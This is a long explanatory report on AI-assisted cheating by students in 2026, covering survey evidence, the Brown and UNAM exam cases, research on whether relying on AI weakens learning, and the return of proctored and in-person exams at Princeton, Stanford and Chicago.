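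By then, *The Graduating Class of 2026 by the numbers* (Lemann and Ory, 2026) had reported a newer and much lower figure, with 25% of that year's seniors admitting they had cheated. The figure for the Class of 2023 was also about 25%, so the 47% looks like an exception.

In the 2026 survey, 33% of seniors said they had used AI on an assignment against the instructor's wishes. Only 25% said they had cheated at all, so at least 8% of respondents had broken a rule about AI without reporting it as cheating. Of those who used AI against the rules, 93% said nobody found out, and only 2.6% faced discipline.

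*The Graduating Class of 2026 by the numbers* (Robinson, Kettles and colleagues, 2026), the introduction to the same survey, reports that only 680 of 1,714 seniors responded. Those who had cheated may have been less willing to respond.

Gallup's 57% covers all weekly AI use, much of it harmless. Students most often said they used AI for help with material they didn't understand. Using AI to write papers comes closest to cheating, and 36% said they did so at least weekly, though some may have had permission. The 36% is probably a share of AI users only, because 64% of the same group reported getting weekly help with coursework, more than the 57% of all students who use AI weekly for anything. Gallup's respondents came from an online panel that people choose to join, so they may not be typical students.

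Gallup's figures allow a rough update of Chirikov's. About 20% of students used AI daily in October 2025, and another 37% used it weekly. If daily users still cheat at the 2024 rate of 26%, weekly users at between 7% and 26%, and everyone else at no more than 7%, then between 8% and 18% of all students cheat with AI. The true figure could be higher if better AI has made cheating more tempting, but growth in use alone doesn't bring the share of students who cheat close to half.

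Pew's 59% is the weakest evidence of the three because the teenagers were describing other people. The New York Times' *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) points out that Pew didn't ask whether they themselves had used chatbots to write essays or other assignments. In a school of 1,000 where 30 students cheat every week, all 1,000 could truthfully say that cheating happens often. The 59% includes 25% who chose only "somewhat often".

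### Cheating before chatbots

Students were already cheating in large numbers before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Sarat cites a 2020 study in which 32% of 840 undergraduates had cheated in some way on an exam. In other research from 2020, 64% of 70,000 high school students admitted to cheating on a test. Both percentages are well above Chirikov's 9%, though the questions were too different for a direct comparison.

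In an earlier Harvard survey, reported in The Harvard Crimson (2013), about 7% of that year's seniors admitted cheating on an exam, and about 7% on a paper or take-home assignment. But they guessed that 18% of their classmates had cheated on exams and 32% on papers. Students either overestimate how much others cheat or under-report their own cheating, and probably do both. This is another reason to be careful with Pew's figure.

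Campus Reform's *17 percent of Harvard’s graduating class admits to cheating in academics* recalls that Harvard investigated nearly half of the class in its 2012 take-home exam case. Although an investigation isn't a finding of guilt, the contrast with the 7% shows that cheating could be far more common in one class than across a university long before chatbots.

### Why one class can far exceed the average

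An average can hide a class like Serrano's. If 5% of students cheat in each of 20 classes and 90% cheat in another class of the same size, the average is 9%, and only the last class makes the news. The hundreds of people who wrote to Serrano aren't a fair sample either, since a teacher with no suspicions had little reason to write.

Chance alone can't explain the gap. Even if every student in ECON 1170 used AI daily and cheated at the 2024 rate for daily users, one would expect about 22 of the 86 to have cheated, not 50 or more.

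Self-selection could explain part of it, because the promise of take-home exams may have drawn in students who planned to cheat. Suppose that 90 of the 1,000 students who could take a course are willing to cheat. If 40 of them enrol, along with 46 of the other 910, then 47% of the class is willing to cheat, compared with 9% of all 1,000. But this requires students who are willing to cheat to be almost nine times as likely to enrol as the others, which would be a large effect for a line in a syllabus.

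The lack of supervision probably mattered more. Lemann and Ory report that nearly 64% of the Harvard seniors who cheated did so on a take-home assignment, essay or project, and fewer than a quarter on a live exam. That is about 16% of all respondents for take-home work and at most 6% for live exams. Some of this difference may be because seniors had done more take-home work than exams.

High stakes make cheating more tempting. Chirikov told Kapoor that students at selective universities feel they need perfect grades to get an internship or a place in graduate school. But stakes can't be the main reason students cheat, because nearly 93% of the Harvard students who cheated had done so on homework, where a single assignment usually counts for little. Students seem to cheat most where it is easiest. Serrano's midterm was as easy to cheat on as homework and counted for much more.

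Cheating also spreads within a class. Students who study together can share one AI answer, as the identical exams at Brown suggest, and those who believe everyone else is cheating have less reason not to. Survey averages include many groups of friends in which nobody started cheating, so they can be lower than the rate in a class where it has spread.

Surveys miss students who deny cheating or don't realise they cheated. If they miss half of those who cheated, the true rate behind Chirikov's 9% is 18%. Serrano inferred his figure from exam scores, so it doesn't depend on students admitting anything, although it could be too high for other reasons. But the surveys count anyone who has cheated in any course, whereas Serrano's figure is for one exam, so his class was more unusual than the percentages alone suggest.

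Jason Gibson caught an even larger share of his students cheating at Alcorn State University than were caught in the Brown class. The Brown case is weak evidence of how many students cheat overall, but it may show fairly well what happens when teachers set unsupervised work that AI can do well. Testing this would require a random sample of courses, because the known cases are mostly the ones bad enough to report.

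### Mexico's online entrance exam

A much larger suspected case occurred at UNAM, Mexico's national university. *Mexico's Top University Cancels 3,000 Exam Scores Over Suspected AI Cheating* (Harvey, 2026) reports that more than 158,000 applicants took UNAM's entrance exam online in May and June 2026. From 2021 to 2025, about 3.5% of applicants answered at least 100 questions correctly. In 2026 that share rose so sharply that UNAM opened a review.

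Unlike Serrano's midterm, this exam had some supervision. The software stopped applicants from opening other browser tabs and used AI to flag suspicious behaviour. Students complained that UNAM relied too much on the software and too little on people. Territorium Life, which made the software, maintains that it worked as intended.

*UNAM analiza resultados atípicos en examen de admisión 2026* (Vázquez, 2026) reports that UNAM created a commission to look into both AI use and answers leaked during the exam. There may have been earlier warning signs. *Examen en línea de la UNAM registraba anomalías desde 2025* (Toribio, 2026) reports that the actuary Arturo Erdély found atypical scores among 90% of those admitted through an online exam in November 2025. A figure that high is hard to explain by a few unusually good applicants, though atypical scores don't prove cheating.

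UNAM annulled about 3,000 of the 2026 exams, or roughly 2%. Harvey attributes this to suspiciously perfect scores, while El Financiero's *UNAM desmiente que se vaya a repetir el examen de admisión 2026* (2026) attributes it to conduct that broke the exam's rules. A high score alone is much weaker evidence against an applicant than something they did during the exam.

The university then retested applicants. Vanguardia's *¿Quiénes deberán repetir el examen de la UNAM?* (2026) reports that a technical committee recommended an in-person "control exam" at the end of July. Applicants who had won places had to take it, as did rejected applicants whose scores reached the historic minimum for their chosen degree and campus, according to El Imparcial's *UNAM aplicará examen presencial de control a aspirantes seleccionados* (2026). Including the rejected applicants made sense because inflated scores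 could have pushed honest applicants below the cut-off.

The new exam decided who got in. Reyes (2026), in *UNAM revela cuántos alumnos fueron aceptados tras repetir el examen de admisión*, reports that 36,885 people took it. Aquino (2026), in *Ingreso a la UNAM, entre alegrías, fallas y cancelaciones*, reports that 20,923 were accepted. In early September, UNAM found places for another 1,743 of the 16,543 applicants who were still eligible, according to Toribio (2026), in *UNAM rescata a más de mil 700 aspirantes*.

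About 43% of those who took the control exam did not get a place at first. This figure doesn't measure cheating, because the group included people UNAM had already turned down once, and an honest applicant can do worse on a second exam. The control exam was also hard on honest applicants. Didier, who won a place in biology in both exams, told Aquino of mixed feelings about the strain of having to secure it twice.

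UNAM has acknowledged that applicants used AI tools, but it didn't record AI use as a separate category and can't say how many of the annulled exams involved it, according to Toribio (2026) in *UNAM admite posible uso de IA en examen de admisión*.

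## Whether relying on AI weakens thinking

Surveys and exam results show how often students let AI do their work, but not how this affects them. Serrano told Gioino that people who leave their work to AI "stop thinking", which could mean three things. A student who always asks ChatGPT for proofs may never learn to write one. An accountant who could once work out a tax bill by hand may lose the skill after years of leaving it to software. Or someone may still have the skill but not bother to use it. That person can start using it again at any time, while the student who never learned to write proofs would first have to learn how.

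The Brown scores are mainly evidence about whether students learned. Many of the 59 who took the final couldn't write the proofs it asked for, although this doesn't show that AI was the reason. The scores can't show that anyone lost a skill, because that would take two tests without AI, one before a period of relying on it and one after, and Serrano had only the final. The midterm partly measured what ChatGPT could do, so a student who went from 100 to 19 may never have been able to write the proofs. The midterm is better evidence that students chose not to think, since anyone who handed in ChatGPT's proof had avoided working one out, whether or not they could have.

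### Getting answers or getting help

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on AI and learning, run at a large high school in Turkey. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers instead of solutions, and the rest without AI. They all then took a test without AI.

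KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% worse on the test. Those with the guarded tutor solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as students without AI, so the hints prevented the harm but didn't improve test scores.

An AI tutor can help students learn when it has them try a problem first. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin, Miller and colleagues tested such a tutor on 194 physics undergraduates at Harvard over two weeks. Each student studied one topic with the tutor and another in a class with experienced instructors, where students worked on problems together. They learned more from the tutor, in less time. KQED reports that Kestin instructed the tutor to encourage students to attempt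 a problem before it revealed the answer, and gave it the feedback notes he had prepared for the class. The experiment tested a carefully built tutor over two lessons, so its results may not apply to a student using ChatGPT alone for a semester.

But ordinary ChatGPT can help too. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 Middlebury College students up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half the students, chosen at random, could use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, they scored about 7 percentage points higher than the other students, who got 56% of the questions right. Some of that lead may have come from breaking the rules of the test, which students in the AI group admitted to more often. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, the lead was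 about 4 points, just within the range that chance could plausibly explain.

Most of the students who used ChatGPT asked it to explain things. About 9% of them used it only to do the work for them, and their essays got much higher marks than those of students without AI. When they wrote another essay without AI a week later, they no longer had that advantage. This fits the Turkish results, but that group was only about six people.

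Contractor and Reyes also combined the results of 14 other randomised experiments. On average, students who had learned with AI scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on tests taken without it, enough to move an average student to about the 58th percentile. The combined results therefore don't support the claim that people who use AI stop learning. However, many of the experiments tested specially designed tutors, and students can instead choose a tool that gives them the answer.

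In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Shen and Tamkin then watched recordings of the developers' screens and found six ways of using the assistant.

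| What the developers did | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Gradually handed over more of the work | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix errors | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then worked to understand it | 24 minutes | 86% |

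The groups averaged only about four people each, so the exact scores mean little. But the last row suggests that getting an answer from AI isn't harmful in itself, as long as people do the thinking at some point. Those developers let the AI write the code and still learned, because they then worked to understand it. A tool that withholds the answer requires that thinking, which users of an ordinary chatbot can skip.

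Developers who wanted to learn may have chosen the better methods and would have done well anyway. Experiments that assign the method at random avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments that steered some students towards using AI to learn, for example by having it withhold answers or requiring students to take notes. In four of them, those students did better on later tests than students who used the same AI without such steering.

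### Studies that last for months

At home, students can also use AI to finish early, which they had little reason to do in the Middlebury experiment. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) examined what happens when they do, using up to 30 months of records for 26,811 secondary school students in one Chinese county. It compared how students' scores changed after they began using AI with the scores of students who never used it.

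Within about six months, the AI users' time on each homework assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45 and their homework scores rose by 18%, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20%. About four in five AI users finished their homework much faster than even the fastest students without AI, and they accounted for most of the drop in exam scores. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam scores to them.

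Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so something else may have caused part of the fall. Gabriel Demombynes, in the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, calls the effect "extraordinarily large". He suggests that some students may have turned to AI when their parents left to find work elsewhere, which could also have hurt their grades. Strömberg and colleagues answer that only five students who weren't using AI had scores fall that far in six months. Family troubles are therefore unlikely to explain most of the fall, but AI's effect could still be smaller than 20%. The students still attended their lessons, so it would be surprising if outsourcing homework alone lowered their marks by a fifth.

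The study also helps separate failing to learn from forgetting. China's entrance exams for high school and college cover several years of material, while the monthly exams cover recent lessons. On the entrance exams, the full loss of 18% to 24% appeared only among students who had started using AI at least two years earlier. If AI had made students forget what they already knew, their entrance exam scores should have fallen about as fast as their monthly scores. The slower decline suggests that students kept most of what they had learned before they used AI and learned less afterwards. The evidence from the entrance exams is weaker, though, because each student takes them only once or twice and few students had used AI for two years.

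*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) found similar signs in the United States without asking students about AI. It used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths programme. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot, but for a graph problem they have to read a plot and manipulate it on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% for high school students, and there was no clear change for Grade 5 pupils. College students didn't speed up on word problems in supervised tests, so they probably hadn't just become quicker at maths.

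They had also learned less. On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. If 70% of students would have answered correctly before, about 64% would now, though the figure could be anywhere from about 57% to almost 70%. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. Rismanchian and colleagues never saw students using AI, but it is hard to think of anything else that would raise scores only on unsupervised tests. Because the records compare later students with earlier ones, they show that newer students know less, but not that any student has lost a skill.

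In a 12-week chess programme, an AI gave one group of students tips at key moments, while another group could also ask it for help whenever they liked. The second group learned less, and the gap was still there weeks after the training ended. Knowledge at Wharton's *When does AI assistance undermine learning* reports that students knew they were asking too often. One told the researchers that asking the AI wouldn't help them win games against humans later, but in a difficult position they clicked anyway. These students weren't being graded and wanted to get better at chess, so harsher punishments for cheating would not have helped them.

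### Whether people lose skills they already have

The study people cite most often for the idea that AI weakens the brain is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab. *Comment on* (2026), a critique by Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, describes the study's design. Fifty-four people wrote essays in three sessions while electrodes on their heads recorded their brains' electrical activity. A third used a language model, a third used a search engine and a third had no help. Eighteen returned for a fourth session, in which some who had used AI wrote without it and some who had written without help used AI.

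Kosmyna and colleagues reported that the AI group had the weakest connectivity, meaning activity in different parts of the brain was less closely linked. Its members also felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. Some of these differences remained when they wrote without AI in the fourth session. The researchers called the harm from relying on AI "cognitive debt".

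Stanković and colleagues calculate that the study needed about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Their standard is strict, but 54 people is still few for so many comparisons, and only 18 took part in the session that matters most for judging whether an effect lasts. Stanković's team also found that the paper reports one result from that session in opposite directions on different pages. Weaker connectivity can also reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation, not necessarily less thinking.

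The poor quoting is easier to explain, since people can't be expected to remember sentences they didn't write. The search engine group did no worse at quoting than those who wrote without help, which fits the evidence that a tool does less harm when people still have to produce the work themselves. These results don't show that anyone lost the ability to write an essay.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested adults on fractions, a skill most of them had learned years before. In one experiment with 585 people, some had an AI assistant for 11 problems and then solved three without it. They got 71% of those three right, compared with 77% for people who had worked alone from the start. The harm was concentrated among those who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. They got 65% right, while those who had asked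 for hints got 76%.

People don't forget how to do fractions in ten minutes. Those who asked for answers had practised less and probably made less effort once the help was gone. They skipped 13% of the final problems, compared with 7% among people who had worked alone. Their pay didn't depend on their answers, so a worker whose job was at stake might try harder.

People who stop bothering could still lose a skill over time. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students' habits, describes a possible cycle in which people hand over a task, get worse at it and so need AI more. Its results also suggest that students don't become more careful with AI as they get older or more experienced with it. The cycle is plausible, because people do get worse at things they stop doing. But researchers would have to follow the same people for much longer than ten minutes to show that it happens.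 Liu and colleagues describe the earlier evidence of such losses as largely correlational.

### The calculator comparison

Friedman's calculator comparison challenges these studies as well as Serrano's exam, because they measure learning by taking the AI away. The strongest form of the argument is that a skill is only worth keeping if people will need it without the tool. Calculators are cheap, reliable and always at hand, so an engineer who has forgotten how to do long division has lost nothing important and has more time for engineering. Shen and Tamkin give a similar example from accounting, where software took over calculation and professionals moved on to finding better tax strategies. If AI can write proofs as reliably as a calculator divides, a low score on a test without AI matters no more than being slow at long division.

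A calculator does only one step of the work. If a word problem asks when two trains will meet, a student with a calculator still has to understand the situation and set up the equation, which is the part the problem is meant to teach. A student with a chatbot can paste in the whole problem and copy the answer without reading either.

One of Friedman's readers also made a reasonable point that people need to know the basics to judge AI's output. Shen and Tamkin point out that people remain responsible for work they supervise rather than do themselves, and in their experiment the AI group fell furthest behind on questions about finding errors. This argument gets weaker as AI makes fewer mistakes.

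People need to understand arithmetic to learn more advanced mathematics, and other school subjects build on earlier learning in the same way. Strömberg and colleagues think gaps in earlier learning may be one reason exam scores kept falling for months after students started using AI. A 13-year-old who uses AI to do algebra hasn't yet learned the mathematics that builds on it, unlike an engineer who no longer does long division by hand.

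The calculator comparison works well for people who have already learned a subject but badly for those still learning it. Serrano's students are somewhere in between. A student who goes on to a doctorate in economics will need to be able to write proofs, while one who goes into marketing probably won't.

### What would show that Serrano is right about workers

Serrano's remark was about workers, for whom there is less evidence and the results are more mixed. Contractor and Reyes describe research in which customer-support agents seem to have learned from an AI assistant. They also report that after working with AI, senior patent lawyers did better without it, but junior ones did not. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's study learned less with AI, but they were learning something new, so they had no existing skill in it to lose.

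A convincing study would start with workers who can already do the job. Researchers would test them without AI, give AI to a randomly chosen half, and repeat the test after a few years. The half without AI would show how much people forget anyway. Both groups would then get a week of practice and another test, since a rusty skill comes back quickly. The researchers would also slip errors into the material that workers have to check, to find out whether they still think when nobody is testing them.

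Suppose workers without AI score 80 on every test and catch 80% of the errors. Comparing the AI group's results with these would show which kind of harm, if any, had occurred.

| Invented result for workers with AI | Test at the start | Test after some years | After a week of practice | Errors caught at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They have lost the skill | 80 | 55 | 60 | 40% |
| The skill is rusty | 80 | 55 | 78 | 40% |
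| They have the skill but don't use it | 80 | 80 | 80 | 40% |
| No harm | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80% |

New workers would need a different comparison, because they have no skill to measure at the start. Researchers could train some with AI and others without it, then compare how well the two groups work unaided a few years later. If the AI group was still behind, Serrano's worry about students who refuse to learn would apply to workers too.

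Even a clear loss of one skill wouldn't show that people "stop thinking". An accountant who can no longer work out a tax bill by hand may spend the time saved thinking harder about a client's business. To support Serrano's warning, researchers would also have to find that workers with AI got worse at solving unfamiliar problems, including ones they had never given to AI, and didn't spend the time they saved thinking about something else.

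## What in-person and handwritten exams would fix, and what they would cost

Serrano told Gioino that the take-home exam was "a thing of the past" and that weekly homework in his courses would not count toward grades in the coming academic year, because students can do it with AI. His colleague Bobby Pakzad-Hurson told The Brown Daily Herald he didn't see how any faculty member "could have any confidence in a take-home exam" after what happened in Serrano's class. Pakzad-Hurson still counts homework, but less than before, so that students have less reason to hand in AI-generated work.

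Lowering the weight of homework reduces what a student gains by copying it. Suppose copying from AI raises a student's homework mark from 70 to 100 but lowers their exam mark by 10 points, for lack of practice. If homework counts for 40% of the grade and the exam for 60%, a student who copies gains 12 points on the final grade and loses 6. If homework counts for only 20%, the student gains 6 points and loses 8, so a student who thinks ahead does the work. If homework doesn't count at all, students gain nothing by copying it, but some will stop doing it.

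That would be a loss, since homework also shows students and teachers what the class hasn't understood. Their colleague Sylvia Kuo said scores on her exams had fallen in the past year, although the content had stayed roughly the same for more than a decade. She took this to mean that students weren't doing the learning. Exams can reveal that problem, but making them more reliable won't by itself get students to practise.

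These rules apply only to the professors who adopt them. In Brown University's *Q&A* (2026), published in August, Provost Francis Doyle agreed that students now have the equivalent of an answer key in an envelope in their desk. He left it to the faculty to work out how to test them.

### Three different requirements

An exam can be in person without being supervised, as Princeton's were for 133 years. A supervised exam doesn't have to be handwritten, since students can type on laptops with the internet switched off. Handwriting alone proves very little about who did the work, because a student at home can copy out ChatGPT's proof.

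| Reform | In person | Supervised | Handwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serrano's new exams | Yes | Sag describes the spring final as proctored | Not specified |
| Princeton, from 1 July 2026 | Already the rule for in-class exams | Required | Not required |
| Stanford, from 1 September 2026 | The teacher decides | Allowed | Not required |
| Chicago law school, first-year core courses, 2026–27 | Required | Not specified | Not required |
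| Blue books (paper answer booklets) | Usually | Usually | Yes |
| Oral exams | Usually | The examiner is present | No |

Svrluga reports that some schools are bringing back blue books and oral exams, or considering it. But the largest changes of 2026 are to supervision.

### Princeton, Stanford and Chicago

Since 1893, Princeton students had pledged not to cheat in exams and to report anyone who did. Faculty rules banned supervision during exams. On 11 May 2026, the faculty voted to require supervision, with one vote against, according to *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams* (Bonette, 2026).

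In *Proctoring of In-Class Examinations* (2026), the proposal that went to the faculty, Jarrett and Gordin explain why the old system was failing. Students could now cheat with small personal devices, which classmates find hard to spot. Those who did notice often reported it anonymously, for fear of being shamed on social media, and the student-run Honor Committee struggled to follow up. Professors had also moved many take-home exams into the classroom since the pandemic, and especially since ChatGPT, which put more strain on the honour system. The UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026) quotes the student newspaper's finding that take-home finals at Princeton had declined over three semesters and that the economics department had begun holding all its finals in person.

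Princeton had already tried the first half of Serrano's remedy, holding exams in person, but this had not been enough without supervision. Its new proctors watch but don't intervene. They note anything suspicious, report it to the Honor Committee and can testify there, while students still judge the cases.

In a survey of 806 students that Bonette cites, 50.1% favoured proctoring and 44.9% opposed it, a gap that could be due to chance even in a random sample. Some opponents argued that teachers and students should trust each other. But Kim Lane Scheppele, a Princeton sociologist quoted in AACRAO's *Princeton introduces proctoring, changing century-old honor code*, said much of the demand for proctoring came from students who felt they could no longer enforce the honor code themselves.

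Proctors were in place by the autumn, and The Daily Princetonian's *Roundup* (2026), an October podcast, discussed their presence at the midterms. In late September, The Daily Princetonian's *AI-related Honor Code cases climb in latest five-year report* (2026) covered the Honor Committee's new statistics. We can't learn much about proctoring from the rise in AI-related cases, because nearly all of those five years came before proctoring began.

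Stanford's honour code dates from 1921 and also relied on students to report each other, which they rarely did. According to the Stanford Daily's *Stanford to begin exam proctoring following pilot program* (2026), students reported two of the 136 violations in 2018–19 and none of the 393 in 2020–21. ChatGPT had not yet been released, so AI can't have caused the increase, which came in a year when the pandemic had moved most teaching online. Brian Conrad, a mathematics professor who worked on the reform, said ChatGPT helped get the proctoring pilot through student government by making an existing problem harder to ignore.

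Stanford's Faculty Senate unanimously approved proctoring in April 2026. *Updates to Stanford's Policy on Proctoring* lets departments and instructors decide whether to use it, but recommends that all sections of a course follow the same practice.

The University of Chicago Law School is going further in the classroom by trying out a ban on laptops, tablets and phones in all first-year core courses in 2026–27, with exceptions for disabilities, designated note-takers and activities that need a device. Students in these courses take exams in class, without the internet, electronic files or apps. In electives, professors can depart from both rules. Under the school's strategy statement, first-year students also learn to use AI in their legal writing course, while they practise writing without it.

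William Hubbard, who chairs the University of Chicago Law School's AI committee, says in *UChicago Law Unveils New AI Strategy* that shortcuts can be very useful in a job but do great damage in education, "when the whole point is to do things the hard way".

### What supervision can fix

The best argument for supervised exams is that they better measure what students know. Sag describes how law professors at the University of Maryland gave their own finals to a series of OpenAI models. One model, o3, earned three A+ grades, an A, an A−, two B+ grades and a B on eight exams. If a chatbot can do that, a teacher can no longer tell from a high mark on a take-home exam whether the student knows any law.

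There is less measured evidence than opinion about what supervision achieves. The most useful evidence comes from the ALEKS maths records that Rismanchian and colleagues studied. Results on supervised and unsupervised tests diverged after ChatGPT's release, because the unsupervised tests no longer reflected what students could do alone.

Stanford's pilot could have directly compared proctored and unproctored exams. Stanford University's *Winter 2025 AIWG Progress Update* (2025) reports a total enrolment of more than 2,000 in the pilot courses. But according to Stanford University's *Faculty Senate votes to allow proctoring, amend Open Access Policy* (2026), the results presented to the senate were impressions. Instructors said that proctoring helped them assess learning and made students less frustrated, and one student called it "more of a fair level playing field". The announcement gives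 no scores or cheating rates with and without proctors.

Teachers at Brown have also reported good results. In The Brown Daily Herald's *AI-assisted cheating pushes some professors to return to in-person exams* (2024), Johnson, a genetics instructor, said that a paper exam in a classroom removed any doubt about which resources students could use. Amalia Culiuc, the applied mathematician, thought the switch had improved learning in her courses. They may be right, but teachers who have just changed their exams aren't neutral judges of it.

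Princeton could now provide better evidence because it introduced proctors in all in-class exams at once. It could compare grades from before and after the change in courses that kept the same kind of exam. David Siebert, who graduated in 1981, predicted in a comment on Bonette's article that overall grades would drop. If they don't, either few students were cheating in exams or the proctors aren't stopping them.

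Supervision also makes exams fairer. Jennifer Schwartz Poehlmann, a chemist who co-chaired Stanford's working group, told the senate that the old system left students to choose between cheating to keep up and reporting their peers. Ana, in the invented prisoner's dilemma, was in much the same position. A supervisor makes cheating riskier for Ben too, so Ana has less to fear from staying honest.

Supervision can also provide separate evidence about each student, the lack of which stalled Serrano's complaint. A proctor can say who held a phone and when. Stanford University's *AIWG Exam Integrity Best Practices* (2025) recommends assigned seats with at least one or two empty places between students. Staff can then compare a suspicious script with those of students seated nearby, without using an AI detector, which couldn't reliably identify the culprit.

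### Time limits and extra time

Serrano liked take-home exams because he could set harder problems than a three-hour exam allows. A student who needs a day to find a good proof may be a better economist than one who finds an ordinary proof in twenty minutes. Conrad, who supports proctoring, called it "very unfortunate" that grades would probably have to depend far more on timed tests.

A teacher can reduce the time pressure by setting an exam that most students can finish in two hours and giving everyone three. To keep the harder problems, Serrano could hand one out a week early, let students discuss it with anyone, including AI tools, and then change an assumption in the exam. Students would have to see where the original proof now failed, which they could do if they had understood it but probably not if they had only memorised ChatGPT's version.

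Several smaller exams would also make a single bad day matter less. If luck typically shifts each exam score by 10 points, it shifts the average of three equally weighted exams by only about 6. Christopher Makler's course at Stanford, described in *Economic Analysis I*, had two midterms and a final in spring 2025, all in person and closed-book. If a student missed one midterm, its weight moved to the other exams. But three exams need three rounds of supervision.

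Sag supports supervised exams but thinks that many law exams reward speed so heavily that extra time for students with disabilities becomes an advantage instead of removing a disadvantage. A third of the students in his Property class received extra time, mostly time and a half and sometimes double time. One student with double time told him that without a word limit he would have written 6,000 words by including his whole course outline. Sag says research has repeatedly found that extra time helps students with and without disabilities. In a class graded on a curve, that gives other students a reason to seek a diagnosis.

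Sag proposes a word limit low enough to constrain every student. A student who types 15 words a minute could write 2,700 words in a three-hour exam. If the limit is 1,500, typing takes 100 minutes, which leaves 80 minutes to think, or 170 for a student given time and a half. The limit stops the second student from writing 1,350 more words than the first, but still leaves them more than twice as long to think. Sag accepts that his remedy only reduces the advantage of extra time.

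His proposal suits law essays better than proofs, because a longer proof doesn't earn more marks. Giving students three hours for a two-hour exam would help Serrano more, because students who have already finished gain little from another 90 minutes.

Sag cites figures showing that the fastest students write by hand about twice as fast as the slowest but type about five times as fast. Blue books would therefore reduce the advantage of speed in an essay exam. They would also exclude some students with disabilities unless the teacher let them type, and a student typing while everyone else writes by hand is easy to identify. Device limits in lessons affect the same students. In National Magazine's *The flap over laptops*, a critic of such limits at the University of Toronto's law faculty says that restricting technology in classrooms "has never improved outcomes for disabled students".

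Extra time also makes cheating harder to prevent. Students told Sag that others had bragged about using AI in unsupervised private exam rooms. He doesn't know whether this is true, but if it is, supervising only the main hall lets students cheat in the rooms where they have the most time.

### Students who were afraid of classrooms

Serrano chose the take-home format for students who can't sit in a classroom because someone was shot in one. Banning take-home exams everywhere would remove the easiest way to accommodate these students.

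Take-home exams had already proved useful after the shooting, when students could not safely gather in a room for an exam. Brown University cancelled in-person exams and refused to let professors hold them over Zoom, but students could still complete take-home exams that professors had assigned before 13 December and have them count. Other students had to accept a grade based on their earlier work.

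As a compromise in an ordinary semester, a few anxious students could take the exam in a small room of their choice, with a supervisor they know. This would require only one supervisor for three hours. The arrangement has a precedent at Princeton, which required a proctor, even under its honour system, when a student took an in-class exam away from classmates. Students who couldn't manage any exam room could do the take-home version and then explain their answers to Serrano in his office or on a walk around campus.

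He would have had to find out how many students needed this. If ten of the 86 did, giving everyone a take-home exam to help them did a lot of harm, because it made the whole class's marks unreliable.

### Cameras in glasses and calculators

Students can still use AI in a supervised exam if they bring it in unnoticed. Svrluga describes calculators with a camera and generative AI inside, and glasses that can give the wearer answers without the professor knowing. Requiring handwritten answers doesn't prevent this, because students can copy the answers from the device.

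Calculators are the easier problem. Makler allowed only simple ones that can't draw graphs or run programs, which a department could buy and hand out. Many courses, including one on proofs, could do without calculators. Olsen College (2026), part of Fairleigh Dickinson University, lets staff collect unauthorised devices at the front of the room and limit re-entry, which deals with phones kept in pockets or used in the toilet.

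Glasses with hidden cameras are harder to police, because a teacher can't confiscate glasses a student needs to read the exam. Staff could inspect unusually thick frames, but this might embarrass students with strong prescriptions. Inspection will also catch fewer cameras as they shrink.

Still, cheating with a device of this kind takes much more effort than cheating on a take-home exam. The student has to buy it, bring it in and use it for hours with a supervisor nearby. Jarrett and Gordin expect proctors to deter many students without ending cheating, and that is a realistic aim. The results of Serrano's final also suggest that hidden AI use wasn't yet common in his class. A model that could produce perfect answers to the midterm should have produced some on the final, but nobody got full marks.

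Oral exams are better protected against smart glasses, because a student who pauses to read from a lens before each answer will look odd. Oral exams may become more attractive if the glasses become cheap.

### Research papers and other long work

A three-hour in-person exam can't test whether a student can find a question, read for weeks and change an argument that isn't working. The Chicago law school considered moving all its writing into supervised sessions but decided against it, because students would lose "sustained and independent effort across hours, days, and weeks". Sag, who calls take-home exams dead for ordinary law courses, admits he has no easy answer for seminars and legal writing.

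Chicago leaves the writing of the required research paper unsupervised, but every student must now discuss the paper in person with the supervising professor after submitting a full draft or the final version. The professor asks about the reasoning and what follows from it. The discussion can be a private conversation or a presentation to the class.

An oral defence is better at testing whether students understand a paper than whether they wrote it. A student who let AI write the paper and then studied it closely might pass. That matters less if the aim is to find out what the student knows, but a great deal if the course is supposed to teach writing.

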